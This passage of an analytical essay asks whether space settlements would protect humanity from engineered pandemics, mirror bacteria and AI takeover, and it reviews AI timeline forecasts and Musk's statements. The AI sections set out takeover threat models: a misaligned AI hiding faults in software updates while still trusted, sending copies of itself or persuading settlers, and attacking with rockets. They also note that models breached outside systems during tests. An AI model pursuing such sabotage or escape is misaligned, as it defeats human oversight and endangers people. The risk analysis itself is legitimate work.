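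Specialists disagree widely about the odds. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider full extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but do not rule it out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is far higher, even allowing for his broader definition of catastrophe.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria began as a scientific curiosity, but the proposal to create them is among the most alarming in recent biology. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It would function normally on its own, but the enzymes and antibodies of ordinary life would fit its molecules badly. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one in small steps.

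In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against ever making mirror bacteria. They included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that the immune system normally cuts foreign proteins into pieces and displays these to the cells that organise a response. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria constantly slip through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy bodies clear them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in animals and crops as well as people.

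Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria might also survive among food of the wrong handedness, because some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but Adamala and her co-authors argue that such safeguards can fail, and that others could remove them fairly easily once a safe version existed. They expect mirror antibiotics and resistant crops to protect some places but never the whole planet.

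"Confronting risks of mirror life" (Science, 2024) could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Human extinction would not necessarily follow, since people in filtered buildings with a supply of mirror antibiotics might survive.

The warning has had some effect. Two scientists who helped write it said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium.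 By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, to prepare for stronger action by governments.

It is hard to decide which mirror-biology research to restrict. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help manufacture those drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to a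 sweeping global framework.

There is still little evidence about the danger itself. Computer simulations by Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that the bacteria would evade immune systems, partly because the sugars that help immune systems tell harmless cells from harmful ones already vary in handedness between species. Laboratories could test this without making anything that can reproduce. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which would help with enforcement and early warning.

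*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the creation of mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. By Musk's own 2017 estimate, a self-sufficient Mars city is at least 45 years away. Agreeing not to make mirror bacteria would also cost far less than building a settlement to survive them, although it works only if everyone complies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that falling costs could increase the number of people able to try making them.

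### Whether AI raises the risk

AI could help more people make a dangerous pathogen by giving them knowledge that once took years of training. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

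The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then asked 46 experts how such skill would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on that test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but it already had. The experts thought that stricter controls on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA would bring the figure back down to 0.4%. An epidemic of that size is far smaller than an extinction event, so the fivefold rise cannot simply be applied to Ord's estimate.

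Answering questions is also easier than doing laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks resembling steps in virus research. It randomly chose half of them to use AI models from mid-2025 and gave the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

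The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists. It is weaker evidence about today's much stronger models, and little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with them. Specialised design tools have advanced too. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. Anthropic and OpenAI both added stricter biological safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. AI has probably raised the risk, though nobody can say by how much, and it also speeds up work on vaccines.

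### How long a journey has to be

Distance protects a settlement only if somebody recognises the disease before infected people mix with the settlers. For a single traveller, this depends on the *silent period*, the time between infection and the first symptoms. It usually lasts one to four days for influenza, about five days for the original COVID-19 virus, one to three weeks for smallpox and one to three months for rabies. Untreated HIV commonly takes around ten years to cause serious illness.

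The Apollo crews took about three days to reach the Moon, so someone infected on launch day with almost any of these diseases could arrive feeling well. A trip to Mars takes six months or more, and symptoms of all of them except HIV and an occasional case of rabies would normally appear on the way. A radio warning from Earth takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars, and settlers could quarantine the newcomers in a separate building.

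The timing of launches widens the gap. Suppose a ship leaves for the Moon every ten days, while all the ships for Mars leave together once every 26 months. Suppose also that a new disease starts spreading on a random day and that, in the worst case, every ship carries an infected passenger.

| Time before anyone recognises the disease | Chance that a ship reaches the Moon first | Chance that a fleet reaches Mars first |
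|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% | 0 |
| 2 weeks | certain | 0 |
| 6 months | certain | 0 |
| 12 months | certain | 23% |
| 24 months | certain | 69% |
| 32 months | certain | certain |

COVID-19 probably spread for six to ten weeks before doctors in Wuhan reported a cluster of cases at the end of 2019. In that time it could have reached a settlement on the Moon, which is a few days away, but not one on Mars, which takes about six to nine months to reach. HIV spread among people for about sixty years before doctors described AIDS in 1981, so it could have reached both unnoticed.

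Fast-acting diseases are the easiest for a Mars settlement to avoid, but they are also the most likely to leave survivors on Earth, because people notice them and isolate themselves. A disease that kills everyone on Earth would probably have to spread undetected for a long time, which would also help it reach Mars. So q is likely to be lowest for the pathogens that contribute most to P.

SpaceX's decision to build on the Moon first gives up most of the protection that distance offers. A lunar city could restore some of it by quarantining every new arrival for six months. With a ship every ten days, that would mean 18 groups in quarantine at once, each with its own air and staff. The city would be under constant pressure to shorten the quarantine, both to grow quickly and because residents would have friends three days away.

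### Samoa and Antarctica

In November 1918 the steamer *Talune* arrived in Western Samoa from Auckland with influenza on board. The New Zealand officials who governed the islands let the passengers land, although some were visibly ill. Roughly 8,500 people, more than a fifth of the population, died within about two months. John Poyer, the governor of neighbouring American Samoa, had learned of the pandemic by radio and quarantined arriving ships. Local people patrolled the shore to turn boats away. American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths in the pandemic and kept its restrictions into 1920.

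The voyage from Auckland was long enough for symptoms to appear, but only American Samoa's government was willing to act on them. It also helped that the islanders could grow and catch most of their own food. A space settlement waiting for medicine would find it much harder to turn a ship away.

Strict rules did not keep COVID-19 out of Antarctic stations. The continent stayed free of the virus through the southern winter of 2020, when almost nobody came or went. That December, 36 people at Chile's O'Higgins base tested positive after a supply ship had called there. A year later, the virus infected about two thirds of the 25 people at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, even though the staff had been vaccinated, tested negative several times and quarantined for ten days in Cape Town.

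An older Antarctic case is more worrying for a Mars settlement. In 1969, six of the twelve men at a British base caught colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. Investigators never identified the germ or worked out where it had persisted. Seventeen weeks is about two thirds of the journey to Mars, so even a crew that looks healthy should probably quarantine for a while after landing.

### A settlement sealed by necessity

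Settlement may help more against pandemics than against any other threat. Nick D and Rob S, in their debate over settlements and shelters, agreed that a pandemic on Earth could not spread to a settlement. That claim is too strong given the stealth scenario, but Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony* also lists pandemics among the dangers that do not spread easily between planets.

A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* gives a good reason to prefer a settlement to a bunker on Earth. A sealed bunker can fail because one resident orders a pizza or leaves a vent open, and nobody may notice until the day it is needed. On Mars, a leak threatens lives within minutes, so the settlers have to maintain their seals every day. The managers of Biosphere 2 were sensible to add oxygen, but doing so broke the isolation, and the crew of any comfortable shelter will face the same temptation.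 (Whether better discipline could fix this for much less money is a question about shelters.)

As a rough guide, suppose that half the extinction risk from engineered pandemics comes from pathogens that a Mars settlement would survive nine times in ten, and half from slower ones that it would survive three times in ten, giving an average q of 0.6. If the settlement is ready after 60 years and the risk is spread evenly over the century, it lowers the century's extinction risk by 1 in 125 on Ord's estimate and by 1 in 42,000 on the superforecasters'. With the same delay, the reduction for asteroids was 1 in 2.8 million. Ord's broader definition inflates the first figure, but settlement still looks far more useful against engineered disease than against asteroids.

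### What would weaken the seal

The settlement is most exposed to disease from Earth while it grows. Supplying a city of a million from Earth could take tens of thousands of ships per launch window, and any of them could carry a pathogen. If the settlers stopped the ships, they would also cut off their own medicines. An independent settlement needs to make vaccines and antibiotics for ordinary infections, because settlers bring their own germs. Long spaceflights appear to weaken the immune system, and dormant herpes viruses often reactivate in astronauts. Descendants who had never been exposed to Earth's common diseases might also be as vulnerable to infections from the next ship as the peoples of the Americas were to diseases brought by Europeans.

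The laboratories that make those medicines could make weapons too. Anyone who wanted to kill all of humanity would have a reason to attack the settlement as well, by sending an infected accomplice or recruiting someone already there. People in a closed town share their air and have nowhere else to go, so a pathogen released there could be deadlier than one released on Earth. Separate habitats with their own air would limit the damage, and several settlements would be safer than one.

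A pandemic would leave Earth's machines, spare parts and medicines in place, and Nick D and Rob S suggest that surviving settlers could return to recover and sterilise them. A settlement that could last ten years alone and still fly to Earth might therefore survive a pandemic on Earth even if it was not yet fully independent. The commenter on *Security Among The Stars* thinks such a partial backup is plausible by 2050 to 2060.

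Whether the plan would work depends on the pathogen. Most viruses that infect only humans would disappear within months or a few years of the last death. Other pathogens could persist in animals or as spores. Anthrax spores kept the Scottish island of Gruinard off limits for nearly half a century after British weapons tests in 1942 and 1943. Mirror bacteria might never disappear, in which case the settlers would have to make everything they needed without help from Earth.

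## Advanced AI: whether distance would protect a settlement

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), a TIME article, describes a conversation at SpaceX's rocket factory between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had met in 2012. Musk explained that people on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation overtook Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people in intelligence and decide to dispose of them. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

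The New York Times gave a different account in December 2023, in which Musk wanted to go to Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had not thought of that, and he invested to be closer to the technology. In an older account, by Maureen Dowd in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, Hassabis called developing superintelligent AI the most important project in the world. Musk countered that this was one reason to settle Mars, as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis, amused, answered that AI would simply follow. All three accounts appeared years after the conversation.

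The differences between these accounts affect how valuable a settlement would be. In TIME's account, Hassabis adds a threat to the list, which raises P, the chance that everyone on Earth dies. Taken alone, that makes a settlement more valuable. In the other two, he doubts that a settlement would survive the new threat. That implies a low q, the chance that a settlement carries on after everyone on Earth has died, so the settlement loses most of its value against AI.

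He had in mind a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An *AI takeover* happens when a misaligned AI gains lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not it kills people. Ord agrees with Hassabis about such an AI. In *The Precipice* he writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they have struck another, but that the danger from unaligned AI is "almost completely correlated" across planets. The other danger he describes this way is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The comparison is imperfect because an AI, unlike vacuum collapse, would need a way to get to Mars and something to gain by going.

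### How a takeover could spread from Earth

An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs. If it killed everyone before machines could run the power stations and factories, it would soon stop working, so an AI able to plan would wait until robots could do those jobs. So if an AI takeover has killed everyone on Earth, automated industry is probably still running and the AI controls the world's launch sites. This assumes a competent AI. One that killed people by mistake, or that had no goals beyond the next few weeks, might leave nothing behind that could threaten Mars.

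An AI that controlled Earth's industry could reach Mars fairly easily. It could wait for the next launch window, and its machines would not need air, food or a return trip. Destroying a settlement also takes much less cargo than supplying one. A 100-tonne load that hit the ground at 6 kilometres a second would release as much energy as about 430 tonnes of TNT, although the thin Martian air would slow it slightly before impact.

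Settlers might see the ships coming months ahead and try to stop them, and a defender who has time to prepare usually has an advantage. But the two sides would be very unequal. The opponent would already have defeated eight billion people. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 million megawatts on average. Even a Martian city of a million people would have only about 19,500 megawatts, or about 1/180 as much, at the higher of the two rates per person that Turyshev calculated for a settlement of 1,000.

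An AI could reach the settlement faster through its computers. Radio and laser signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. In a pandemic this speed helps the settlers, because a warning can arrive months before the next ship. It helps much less against an AI, because a harmful message travels as fast as a warning about it. A link that carries 100 megabits a second could deliver a program of a trillion bytes in about 22 hours. An AI on Earth could not steer machines on Mars from second to second, because a signal and its reply take between 6 and 44 minutes. It would have to send a copy of itself or a simpler program, or persuade a settler to do its work. Any of these methods would require a person or machine on Mars to accept what arrives, and a full copy would also need powerful computers to run on.

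SpaceX's plans suggest that both would be available. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, quotes Jim Cantrell, a member of the company's founding team, as saying that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up". Cantrell expects the robots to rely on central computers in satellites rather than each carry a capable AI. In July, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch 100,000 satellites that would serve billions of AI-powered devices on Earth and on the Moon. A signal from Earth takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so whoever controlled those satellites could direct a lunar city's robots almost in real time. Robots on Mars would need computers nearby, but their software would probably still come from Earth, at least in the early decades.

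An AI could hide a fault in an update to that software years before a takeover, while people still trusted the AI. Cutting the link to Earth on the day of the takeover wouldn't remove updates the settlers had already installed. A settlement might also be at risk if it ran copies of the model that took over Earth, because those copies might have picked up the same goals in training and might act on them without any signal from Earth.

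All this assumes that the settlers could not find the fault, or could not keep a hostile program out. In 2026, models from several AI companies entered real outside computer systems during tests. Those incidents fell far short of capturing a settlement, but they make it harder to assume that a capable model will stay where people put it. Settlers could protect themselves with simple controllers, hand-operated valves and programs short enough for a person to check line by line. With less help from robots, they would have to do more of the work themselves, so the settlement would need more people and take longer to become able to live without Earth.

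An AI that had got into the settlement's systems, or had ships overhead, could easily destroy the habitats. Unlike people on Earth, settlers on Mars could not breathe for long if the electricity failed or if they had to flee a burning building. The metres of soil that protect them from cosmic rays would also give some protection from bombardment, but an attacker could aim at the power plants on the surface instead. Hiding would be difficult because a settlement of 1,000 people using 19.5 megawatts would eventually give off nearly all of it as heat, which would stand out on a planet with an average temperature of around −60°C. Many small, scattered settlements with separate power supplies would be harder to wipe out than one large city. Before the readiness date, the AI could simply stop sending cargo instead of attacking.

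### Whether an AI would have reasons to act

To threaten a settlement, an AI would need a motive as well as the ability to destroy it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, argue that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. They reason that almost any goal is easier to pursue with more matter and energy, and people take up some of both. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a much more serious competitor than people themselves.

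The second reason applies especially to a settlement that could survive without Earth. Settlers who could make their own computer chips, and who had just learned what happened on Earth, might have the means and the desire to build their own AI. The industry that protects them from asteroids and volcanoes would therefore also make them more worth attacking. A primitive settlement would look less threatening, but it would also be less likely to last.

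The argument about resources is weaker in the short run, because Earth has plenty of metal and sunlight and an AI might not need anything from Mars for decades. The argument also depends on the AI having open-ended goals, so that it always has a use for more resources. An AI with a limited task might stop when it had finished.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a misaligned AI might still care about people a little, and that it could keep humanity alive using a tiny share of the solar system's resources. This is a reasonable basis for hope, and Yudkowsky and Soares may be too confident in dismissing it. But it adds little to the case for settling Mars, because an AI that cared enough to spare a few thousand settlers would probably spare some people on Earth as well. An AI that ignored small, harmless groups would have even less reason to attack herders in Mongolia than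 engineers on Mars. In most cases where the AI would leave the settlers alone, humanity would survive without them.

Distance would help mainly if an AI killed people as a side effect rather than on purpose. For example, it might cover Earth with factories and power plants until the planet was too hot or too polluted for people. Settlers on Mars would be spared for as long as the AI had no use for that planet, but that might be only a few decades.

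### Why a more distant settlement would gain little

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how hard it would be to expand through space. They imagined a civilisation with advanced automation that dismantles the planet Mercury and turns the material into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that it would take about three decades. The civilisation then uses the energy to launch small probes, each able to build copies of itself from material it finds. Launching enough probes to reach every galaxy within range would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

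The calculation comes from work on why we see no signs of alien life, and nobody has yet built a self-copying machine of the kind it assumes. It shows only that nothing in known physics would force a civilisation with such machines to use a lot of resources to expand. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth would have these machines or good prospects of building them. Mars would then be a source of building material a few months away.

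Dyson thought that people would be safe from disasters in the solar system once they had reached another star. His cautious design would take roughly 1,300 years to reach the nearest one. A probe travelling at half the speed of light, the slowest speed Armstrong and Sandberg considered, would get there in about nine years. Even if it left a thousand years after Dyson's ship, it would arrive first.

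### Settlers who cut contact on purpose

Some defenders of settlement accept that an AI could spread by radio but deny that it would reach everyone, because a signal needs a receiver. Europeans crossed the Atlantic to get away from governments and churches they disliked, and some people would presumably go to Mars or beyond for similar reasons. Others might go specifically to preserve humanity. Such groups could refuse all contact with Earth and watch for neighbours who broke the rule. Some might use their own AI to keep other AIs out, while others might renounce modern technology altogether. If there were many settlements, humanity would survive as long as one of them kept the AI out.

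This is a good answer to the idea that bad software would automatically infect every world. It also fits what is known about pandemics, since American Samoa escaped influenza in 1918 by turning ships away. But ignoring messages is easier than stopping a missile. An AI that controlled Earth's rockets could send machines to a settlement that had cut off communication, and a spacecraft can cross most of the solar system in about ten years.

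A settlement that relies on medicines or chips from Earth cannot cut contact either, so isolation becomes possible only after the readiness date. Settlers on Mars could not give up technology, because they would need it to breathe. Giving it up might work on a planet with breathable air and usable soil, but Earth is the only one known. Settlers who built a superintelligence to defend the settlement would have to make it do what they intended, and everyone on Earth would have just died because people there had failed to do that.

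Partial isolation may be more practical. A settlement could refuse software and conversation but still listen for one simple tone, which people on Earth would transmit as long as all was well. A tone carries too little information to convey a program or an argument. An AI could imitate it, so silence would be stronger evidence of trouble than the tone would be of safety.

Some invented numbers show how much isolation might achieve. Suppose that an AI that has killed everyone on Earth has a 90% chance of moving against Mars. Suppose also that it can attack through software or with rockets, and that each method, independently of the other, would succeed four times in five. At least one of them then works 96% of the time, so

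**q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.96 ≈ 0.14**

If the settlers closed off the software route completely, q would double to 0.28, but they would still probably die. If the AI were much better at war than the settlers, both values of q would fall towards 0.10, the chance that it leaves Mars alone.

Adding settlements makes it more likely that at least one survives only to the extent that their fates are independent. If ten settlements face separate dangers and each has a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. If all ten face the same AI, and its goals and abilities lead it to destroy either all of them or none, the chance stays at 10%. The real chance would lie between these figures, probably nearer 10% within the solar system, where one attacker could reach every settlement in turn.

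Even a low q matters when the threat is likely. Ord's "almost completely" leaves room for a small chance of survival, though he puts no number on it. Ignoring timing, if his odds for AI and for nuclear war both meant extinction, a settlement with a q of just 0.01 against AI would remove as much risk as a perfect one would against nuclear war. The objection that AI would follow people to Mars is therefore a reason to greatly lower the estimated value of a settlement against AI, but not to leave AI out of the calculation. That would require showing that q is thousands of times smaller for AI than for other threats.

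### AI disasters that might stop at Earth

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe in several ways that don't involve a takeover. An AI might cause damage without having any further plans, or people might cause damage with its help. In these cases, distance would protect a settlement about as well as it would if AI had played no part.

| Disaster | Would it kill everyone on Earth? | Would an independent Mars settlement survive? |
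|---|---|---|
| A takeover by an AI that eliminates people | Yes | Probably not |
| A takeover by an AI that keeps people alive | No | Probably, but perhaps under the AI's control |
| People use AI to make a deadly pathogen | Possibly | Often, if somebody notices the disease in time |
| AI helps to start a nuclear war or makes one worse | Very unlikely | Probably, unless somebody attacks it |
| A program wrecks power, communications and trade, and goes no further | Very unlikely | Yes, if its own computers are not affected |

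A settlement is most useful in the third case. If AI helps someone make a pathogen, the disease still has to travel by spacecraft, so the previous section's points about silent periods and quarantine apply. A war that AI helped start would darken the sky no more than any other war with the same weapons, and some people in the southern hemisphere would probably survive it.

The last case, which is easy to confuse with a takeover, is a self-copying program that spreads through the world's computers and shuts down power stations, ports and banks, but has no aim beyond spreading. Billions of people might go hungry, but farmers and fishing communities that need little electricity would survive, so humanity would not depend on the settlement. The settlement might be in more danger than those communities. If the shutdown came before its readiness date, it would lose its supplies, and if its air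 plants ran the same software as the power stations, it could fail within hours.

An AI takeover that left people alive would not count towards P, but a free settlement would then be valuable as the last place where people decided their own future. An AI strong enough to rule Earth could probably also rule a settlement on Mars, using the same routes it would use to destroy one. But it might let a few thousand distant people govern themselves, as empires have sometimes done with remote islands, until they tried to build a rival.

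Suppose, then, that nine tenths of the extinction risk from AI comes from takeover, with a q of 0.02, and one tenth comes from pathogens that people make with its help, with the q of 0.6 used earlier for engineered pandemics. The average is

**q = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078**

More than three quarters of the protection comes from scenarios without an AI takeover, which make up a tenth of the risk. A settlement ready today would remove a 1 in 130 risk on Ord's estimate for AI and a 1 in 3,400 risk on the superforecasters'. Part of this benefit may already be counted under engineered pandemics, because a forecaster could reasonably put a disease made with AI under either heading. Adding up a settlement's value across all the threats could therefore count those cases twice.

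### Musk's changing answers

Musk first responded to Hassabis by getting involved in AI. According to Isaacson, he argued at his 2013 birthday party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought machines that surpassed people would be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own kind. Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, then helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight. He remained interested in Mars, and in the spring of 2023 he speculated about whether people could build a lasting settlement there before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. He told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and that he also had to make AI safe and was therefore starting an AI company, xAI.

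In early February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, so the company that promises a refuge on Mars now also develops advanced AI, one of the threats. In the announcement, Musk described the goal as a "sentient sun" and predicted that data centres in orbit would pay for bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. AI revenue may well be the only way to afford a city on Mars. But the formula for the value of a hedge holds only if building the hedge does not change P. With P at 10% and a q of 0.078, the settlement lowers the risk of extinction by 0.78 percentage points. If the AI work that paid for it raised P from 10% to 11%, the total risk would be 11% × (1 − 0.078), or 10.1%, slightly higher than the 10% risk with neither the settlement nor the AI work. One company among several probably changes P by much less than that, and Musk would say that xAI lowers it.

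A few days after the purchase, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Musk, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (Patel, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises its passages on AI in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026). Musk said that if silicon intelligence came to exceed biological intelligence a millionfold, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years. He was not sure that AI was the main risk he worried about, and said the important thing was to spread consciousness and intelligence, ideally including the human kind. He added that people could at least try to give AI the right values.

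Musk thinks curiosity is the right value for an AI. He argues that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes, and would therefore help it expand. He told Isaacson much the same in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that an AI could understand the universe without any people in it. If it wanted interesting things to study, it could make more interesting ones than us, and if it did keep us, we might not like being studied. He also reports that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there. He quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the idea that people can only hope AI will find them worth keeping, because governments could agree to ban the development of superintelligence.

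Mowshowitz's objection to curiosity seems right. But even if Musk is right and an AI would find people too interesting to lose, it would protect them on Earth, where nearly all of them live, and a settlement would add almost nothing as a hedge against AI. Musk's February remarks therefore weaken the survival argument whether the AI's values are good or bad. People would not need a refuge from an AI with good values, and moving to Mars would not help them control one with bad values.

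Musk also predicted in that interview that, within five years, SpaceX would be launching more AI into space each year than the total on Earth. Mowshowitz gives Musk's dates no weight. But if Musk is even partly right about the direction, the computers would already be in orbit and the same company would control the rockets, so an AI takeover would not have to start on the ground and then reach space.

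In July Musk claimed that Mars could shield people from rogue AI. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning, or with what Musk had said five months earlier. The claim could hold if the AI stayed on Earth because it was weak or had limited aims. It could also hold if a friendly AI guarded Mars against a hostile one, but then the friendly AI would protect the settlers more than the distance would.

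By September, according to the All-In Podcast's *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (2026), Musk wanted the big AI companies to test one another's models for safety and deception, a system he compared to film ratings. Competing companies have a motive to find one another's mistakes, though they also share an interest in avoiding strict rules. The scheme is meant to lower P, so it would protect everyone, not only the people who had left Earth.

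Musk's most recent statement comes from an interview with Liel Leibovitz for *Tablet* magazine, which opened the series "God Coded" on 1 December, according to Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?*. Kommersant's *Маск назвал три угрозы, способные уничтожить цивилизацию* (2026) reports that Musk named natural disasters, a world war and uncontrolled AI as things that could destroy civilisation, and thought the chance of one of them was above zero. This time he proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He feared a new dark age like the one after the fall of Rome, when people in western Europe forgot how to build aqueducts. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026) adds that he expects civilisation to recover from a collapse if a core of it remains.

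An archive is much cheaper than a settlement and needs no air, but it protects against a different danger. Its q is zero because it has no people in it, so it can help only if some people survive elsewhere and have lost knowledge they need. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) points out that Musk has not explained what the archive would be made of, how it would last, or how later generations would read it. Survivors who had lost basic engineering knowledge could hardly fly to the Moon to consult it. The archive could broadcast its contents by radio if it still had power and somebody on Earth still had a receiver. For most disasters, copies in dry mines and mountain vaults on several continents would be easier to reach. Neither the archive nor these copies would help after an AI takeover that eliminated humanity, because nobody would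 be left to use them.

Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese-language selection from the same interview, includes Musk's argument for keeping humans as a last-resort backup for AI. He expected machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have shown that they can adapt to conditions on Earth. This is a sensible reason for an AI to keep people alive, if it would accept the argument, but it applies much better to Earth than to Mars. Settlers on Mars would need working machines to breathe, so a failure that stopped the machines would kill the people too.

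## Advanced AI: whether a settlement could be ready in time

A settlement that could withstand an AI takeover would still be useless if the takeover came before the settlement could survive without Earth. There might be a century's warning of an asteroid impact, which Salotti thought long enough to build an autonomous settlement on Mars, but there may be only a few years' warning of an AI takeover. Turyshev points out that because an independent settlement takes decades to build, a few years' warning helps only if one already exists.

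### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's forecasters all judged on 10 November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much.

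Until then, even the group's member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. This is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but the estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. One of the group's simpler extrapolations gives mid-2028 instead.

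Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, or around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. He would test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

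Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar that he calls *minimal AGI*, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later.

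These are forecasts of AI's abilities, not of a catastrophe. An AI could reach these milestones and still do what its makers want. A hostile AI would also have to wait for enough robots to replace human workers, which might take years. The danger could therefore begin well after the milestones, and nobody knows how long it would last.

### The case for slower progress

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that organisations can adopt a new tool only as fast as they can test it and change how they work, however capable the tool is. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Other sceptics point out that a person can learn a new task from a few examples, while AI systems need enormous numbers of them and cope badly with situations unlike their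 training. They doubt that making the systems larger will fix this. One of them puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and government offices will adopt AI slowly, but a misaligned AI would not wait for anyone to adopt it. Their argument still applies to anything an AI needs physical machines to do. Their argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because a company has to teach an AI a skill only once and can then copy that AI as often as it likes.

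The recent record also counts against the slowest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also been too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same way, AGI would arrive by about 2035 at the latest. (This extends a rule about short forecasts to a much longer one, so it is only a rough guide.)

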